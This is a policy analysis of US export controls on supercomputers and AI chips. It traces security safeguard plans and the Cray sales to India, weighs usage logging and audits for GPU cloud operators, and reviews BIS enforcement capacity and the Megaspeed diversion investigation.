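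### What the supercomputer licences required

Buyers in riskier countries had to sign a *security safeguard plan*. BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, a version from 2006 or later, includes these terms:

- The computer's software admits only authorised people and generates logs of their use.
- The buyer's security staff approve every user, inspect programs as necessary and remove any that break the licence conditions.
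- They also inspect the logs and keep them for at least two years.
- Nobody may run programs on the machine remotely unless BIS has authorised it. If it has, the buyer must keep an audit trail of all users.
- US officials may inspect at short notice, analyse the programs and compare the logs with the uses that the licence allows.

These terms applied to "Tier 3" countries, which in the 1990s included China, Russia and India. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* adds that US agencies could impose further conditions on riskier buyers. According to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, somebody at another site might have to sign an addendum if people there could run programs of their choice on the computer. Military users and universities usually needed their own government to certify the plan.

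The requirement still exists. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an unofficial copy of the EAR from August 2026, says anyone applying to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country must include a signed safeguard plan. This makes the requirement a closer precedent for usage logging than the abolished 2024 data-centre programme. But the supplement covers AI chips in separate paragraphs, which require a purchase order and the total TPP but don't mention a plan. It is unclear whether BIS would require a plan for a server full of AI chips.

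### The Cray sales to India

When India tried to buy a computer from Cray, the leading American maker, the US government at first wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that by December 1986 observers widely believed Washington had given up both demands, although the terms were secret.

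The United States and India signed an agreement in October 1987, after India accepted a less powerful computer than it had wanted (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer, at a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi, was under "direct US security" until 1994, but doesn't explain whether this meant resident American staff.

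The safeguards may have prevented some misuse. In 1992, the Indian press reported that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the Cray for work on combat aircraft and missiles. Cray officials cited these reports as evidence that the safeguards worked, according to Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. Cray had an interest in saying so, but the reports came from Indian newspapers that were complaining about American highhandedness. If the reports are accurate, a rule about who could log in stopped the engineers before there was any use to record.

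A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials spent two years arguing about how to prevent its diversion to weapons work. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992. Cray couldn't find another buyer for the machine, which was by then out of date, and used it to test spare parts.

### How well the government checked

Commerce officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), they had also made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and considered the exporter responsible for monitoring the safeguard plans.

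Officials visited some computers, mainly to confirm where they were. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no training specific to computers. Somebody with the right skills could find out what the computer was doing from its internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

Even the location checks were incomplete. Congress required a check on every computer above a certain speed exported to a Tier 3 country. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that Commerce had completed 104 of the 390 checks for the first year's exports, and only one of 191 in China. China refused visits to computers shipped before an agreement in June 1998, and many later shipments lacked a Chinese certificate that the agreement called for. All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished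 one found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

A visit could also miss changes to the machine. IBM installed a licensed computer in India in 1994 and made it about four times as fast in 1997, apparently without the necessary licence, according to *Made in America?* by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. An inspector who only confirmed the computer's address would have missed the upgrades.

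### Why the controls were relaxed

In January 1996, the US government raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, and the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. The Commerce Department told GAO that computers were improving quickly, widely available, hard to control and of limited importance for national security. Buyers could also add processors or connect ordinary computers together without the maker's knowledge.

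GAO found that the Stanford University study behind the decision had little evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them. Congress tightened the rules after illegal sales to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, but BIS later loosened them again. In 2006 it removed the section of the EAR devoted to high-performance computers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The safeguard plan remained a requirement for licence applications.

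We can't learn much from this about whether logging works. Most buyers stopped having to keep logs because their computers no longer needed a licence, and GAO found nobody in government reading the remaining logs.

### A supercomputer and a rented cluster

| | Supercomputer around 1990 | Rented GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One machine at a known address | Dozens to thousands of servers, sometimes at several sites |
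| Users | People the buyer has approved | Tenants who may change every month |
| Remote use | Forbidden without permission | The operator's business |
| Purpose | Named in the licence, such as weather forecasting | Whatever the tenants want |
| Programs | Open to the buyer's security staff | Often confidential, even from the operator |
| Main purpose of the log | Showing that approved people did approved work | Showing how much computing each company could use |

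The supercomputer plan relied on somebody reading the programs, which an operator can't easily promise to do today because its tenants would object. But a limit set in total processing performance (TPP) is easier to check than a ban on missile design, since the regulator needs to know only which company had which chips. Hourly digests would also stop the operator from rewriting its log before an inspection.

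### An audit from baseline to sanction

For the operator in the previous section, with 4,000 H100s and a limit of 12,000,000 TPP per restricted-country company, an audit could go like this:

| Step | What happens | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An inspector counts the chips, notes their serial numbers and checks who owns each tenant | BIS, the host government or a private auditor, using the chipmaker's sales list |
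| Periodic report | Every month, the operator reports the most chips each tenant held at once | Operator |
| Anomaly | In June, two new tenants with 400 H100s each turn out to share an address | BIS or the auditor |
| Query | The operator has 14 days to explain | BIS or the auditor |
| Inspection | An inspector reads the customer file and interviews staff | BIS, if the host country agrees, the host government or the auditor |
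| Finding | Both tenants belong to one Chinese company, which therefore has 12,665,600 TPP | BIS |
| Sanction | BIS fines the operator or stops further shipments | BIS, or a court in a criminal case |

The two tenants might instead have hired the same agent to register their companies. The operator could show this in its reply, and the case would end without an inspection. Late replies and missing reports should themselves count as violations. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would do better to withhold information.

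Everyone who could run these steps has a weakness. BIS can punish an operator but can't enter a foreign building without permission. A private auditor may hesitate to offend the operator that pays it. A host government can enter the building but may not want to drive away a large investor. According to GAO, the British, German and French governments did such work in the 1990s, checking American computers on their own territory and giving the US government the results.

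The chipmaker knows the most about the hardware, but it could lose a customer each time it reports a violation. It should therefore send BIS its full sales list and any inventory records it holds, and let others decide whether something is wrong. The licence could also forbid the chipmaker to warn the customer about a query.

### Nine violators and fifty false alarms

Suppose BIS monitors 1,000 sites, of which 10 are breaking their licences. A test that flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites would flag, on average, 9 violators and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 honest sites. Only about 15% of the flagged sites (9 of 58.5) would be violators.

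The test is fairly accurate, but only one site in 100 violates its licence. If BIS punished every flagged operator, it would mostly punish innocent ones.

BIS could give the flagged sites a second test, such as comparing the operator's customer file with company registers. If this test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag 8.1 of the 9 violators and about 2.5 of the 49.5 honest sites.

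| BIS inspects a site if | Violators flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flagged sites in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags it | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Both tests flag it, with unrelated errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Both tests flag it, but half of the first test's false alarms recur | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |
| Either test flags it, with unrelated errors | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% |

Weaknesses shared by two tests can cause false alarms as well as missed violations. If one test checks for unexplained electricity use and the other for unexplained heat, a site with an inefficient old power supply could easily fail both.

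Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If BIS ran the first test every month and its errors were independent from month to month, the test would raise 594 false alarms a year, and 46% of honest operators would face at least one. Adding a second independent test would reduce the total to about 30, but each round would miss about two of the ten violators instead of one, though BIS could still catch them in later months.

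### How many cases BIS could handle

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from about $191 million the year before. In 2024 BIS had between 500 and 600 staff, including roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In recent years it has typically made somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, on all kinds of controlled goods.

If BIS sent somebody to investigate each of the 594 false alarms, it would use more than half of those visits, leaving fewer for machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else it controls. About 30 false alarms would be manageable. Baseline visits to 1,000 sites would be harder to fit in because they would take up nearly a whole year's checks. BIS would probably need private auditors or host governments to do most of them.

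Commerce complained of a similar strain in 1999. It said that the checks Congress had ordered on computers took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible, because powerful computers were getting cheaper. GAO noted that Commerce couldn't name a case in which it had skipped another check for this reason.

### What BIS can do to a foreign operator

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose an administrative fine for each violation of about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also revoke licences, bar a company from receiving American goods, or put it on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

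Whether a fine would deter an operator depends partly on whether BIS can collect it. Suppose an operator rents 758 H100s to a Chinese company for a year without a licence, at $2.60 per chip-hour instead of the $2 other customers would pay. The higher rent earns it about $4 million extra. If BIS bases the fine on hardware worth $30,000 a chip, the maximum is about $45 million, and a 9% chance of paying it would cancel the gain. If BIS bases it on the year's rent, the maximum is about $35 million, and it would take about a 12% chance to cancel the gain.

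An operator with no American assets might never pay a fine, and its government might refuse to extradite its managers. BIS's best threat is then to cut off supplies. This would hurt an operator that needs spare parts and the next generation of chips, but matter less to one that planned to make a quick profit and close, because the chips it already had would keep working.

The government prosecutes smugglers. dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* reports that in November 2026 the government said it had charged 17 defendants under the Trump administration, in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over computers for the Russian weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million, then the maximum fine. But these cases were mostly about where hardware went. Proving that an operator let the wrong company log in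 would depend much more on usage records.

### What usage logs would have shown about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Since 2024, the US government has been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted NVIDIA's chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody had been charged when The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* recounted the case.

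In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Washington had historically allowed such rentals. Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing chips to Malaysia and Indonesia that June. A year later, BIS agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. NVIDIA put the company on an internal "no sell" list the same month. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA's visitors look at some boxes.

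Bloomberg then compared trade records with what NVIDIA had told the government, and found that Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips than NVIDIA said it had seen in their data centres. After Bloomberg asked about this, NVIDIA visited separate warehouses and said it found boards containing chips there, but wouldn't say how many.

| Claim | Status | What an honest usage log would have shown |
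|---|---|---|
| Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips | Reported, and legal at the time | Alibaba's account, its chips and its hours |
| Many imported chips weren't in the data centres | Bloomberg's analysis, partly explained by NVIDIA's warehouse visits | No entries for those chips |
| Deliveries continued after NVIDIA's sales block | Reported from trade records | New serial numbers, once Megaspeed switched the chips on |
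| Somebody moved chips to China | Under criminal investigation | Chips that stopped reporting or never started, but not where they went |

The logs would have been most useful alongside the import records. If BIS had required Megaspeed to enrol each chip within, say, 60 days of delivery, it could have asked about the missing ones long before a journalist did. A long delay would also have been a reason to ask, because a company that leaves 10,000 chips in boxes for six months gives up about $88 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour.

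Logs might equally have helped to clear Megaspeed. If the chips were waiting in a warehouse, their serial numbers would later have appeared in its data centres, which would have been good evidence that nobody had smuggled them. But a dishonest operator could have reported false serial numbers or claimed that the chips were still in storage, so somebody would still have had to open the boxes and check the chips.

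### NVIDIA as a witness and a seller

In October 2025, NVIDIA said that it had made its own inquiry and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted Megaspeed's chips. It added that the US government hadn't asked it to restrict the company. It didn't mention that it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

The block may have had little effect. The following month, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips from a company that assembles NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, later indicated in testimony that NVIDIA might not have told its assembly partners about the block. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, citing The New York Times, reports that large shipments continued for eight months. NVIDIA says it got BIS's permission before replacing faulty parts for Megaspeed.

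Jensen Huang also testified that he had begun a personal relationship with Alice Huang in 2024, so the seller's interest in this customer wasn't only financial. Denar.mk's *Нови проблеми Nvidia*, citing Reuters, reports that House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether NVIDIA influenced the investigation. NVIDIA replied that it talks to officials to provide information, answer questions and seek guidance, and BIS said it conducts all its investigations according to the rules. Nobody has established that NVIDIA interfered, but a regulator that relied on NVIDIA's summary of its visits in October 2025 would have had a more reassuring picture than NVIDIA's own sales staff did.

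Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December 2026. According to *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю*, which cites Bloomberg, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang now accepted that some chips had been diverted to China. Huang had previously said there was no evidence of this. The change in NVIDIA's position is important, but it isn't a finding against Megaspeed. The Justice Department has subpoenaed NVIDIA as a witness, not a suspect, and its investigation could still end without charges. The Senate Banking Committee also summoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in December about his department's role (LB.ua, *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю*, 2026).

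The American and Singaporean governments didn't work together smoothly either. Singapore says it first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June 2025 check. It later asked several times for American help with its own investigation and says it received "limited information or assistance". BIS will have to share what it knows with host governments if it wants them to inspect data centres.

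### Compliance costs and delay

An operator already keeps most of the data for billing, so its main new costs would be staff and audits. Suppose these come to $400,000 a year. An operator that rents out 1,000 H100s all year at $2 per chip-hour earns $17.5 million, so the cost is about 2.3% of its revenue. If the cost stayed the same for an operator with 10,000 chips, it would be about 0.2%. Uniform rules would therefore favour large operators.

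Delay could easily cost more than compliance. If a dispute about the logging terms held up 1,000 chips for two months, the operator would lose about $2.9 million in rent, seven times the annual cost of compliance in this example. The chips would also lose value during the delay, as the second Cray did.

BIS can reduce delay by publishing standard terms in advance. It told supercomputer exporters that getting the buyer to sign the safeguard plan early could substantially shorten processing time. A standard logging condition might do the same for AI chips, as long as other agencies don't reopen the terms for each buyer.

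### Would buyers go elsewhere?

After years of licensing disputes, India's government spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked many ordinary processors. By 1993, the Param's 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Cray's director of international trade said that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies.

The Param wasn't a full substitute, though. In 1996, India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray because the machines it had built itself would have needed modifying for some high-speed work. A companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that American makers knew of no sales they had lost to foreign vendors in Tier 3 countries. None of their foreign subsidiaries claimed to be losing sales because of licensing delays.

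GAO's finding is limited because it came from the companies after the government had relaxed the controls. It counted sales lost to foreign vendors, so it might not include a country that gave up on importing and built its own computer. Also, the American makers' main foreign rivals were in Japan and Germany, which had similar export controls. A buyer who objects to logging today could turn to Chinese chips, which BIS doesn't license, but might have to accept weaker hardware and rewrite software.

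Supporters of logging argue that it could increase exports, because BIS could approve buyers it would otherwise refuse. Some evidence supports this. The 1987 Cray sale was the first of its kind to a non-Western country, and the safeguards helped make it possible. In 1998 and early 1999, US agencies objected to 101 proposed computer exports, then licensed 16 of them, all on the condition that the buyer follow a safeguard plan.

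The other 85 didn't go ahead under those applications, although some exporters had withdrawn theirs for commercial reasons. The second Cray sale also failed, even though Cray considered its safeguards adequate. An operator that offers to keep logs can't count on a licence unless BIS says beforehand what it will approve in return. BIS would have little reason to approve more chips based on logs that it didn't have the staff to read.
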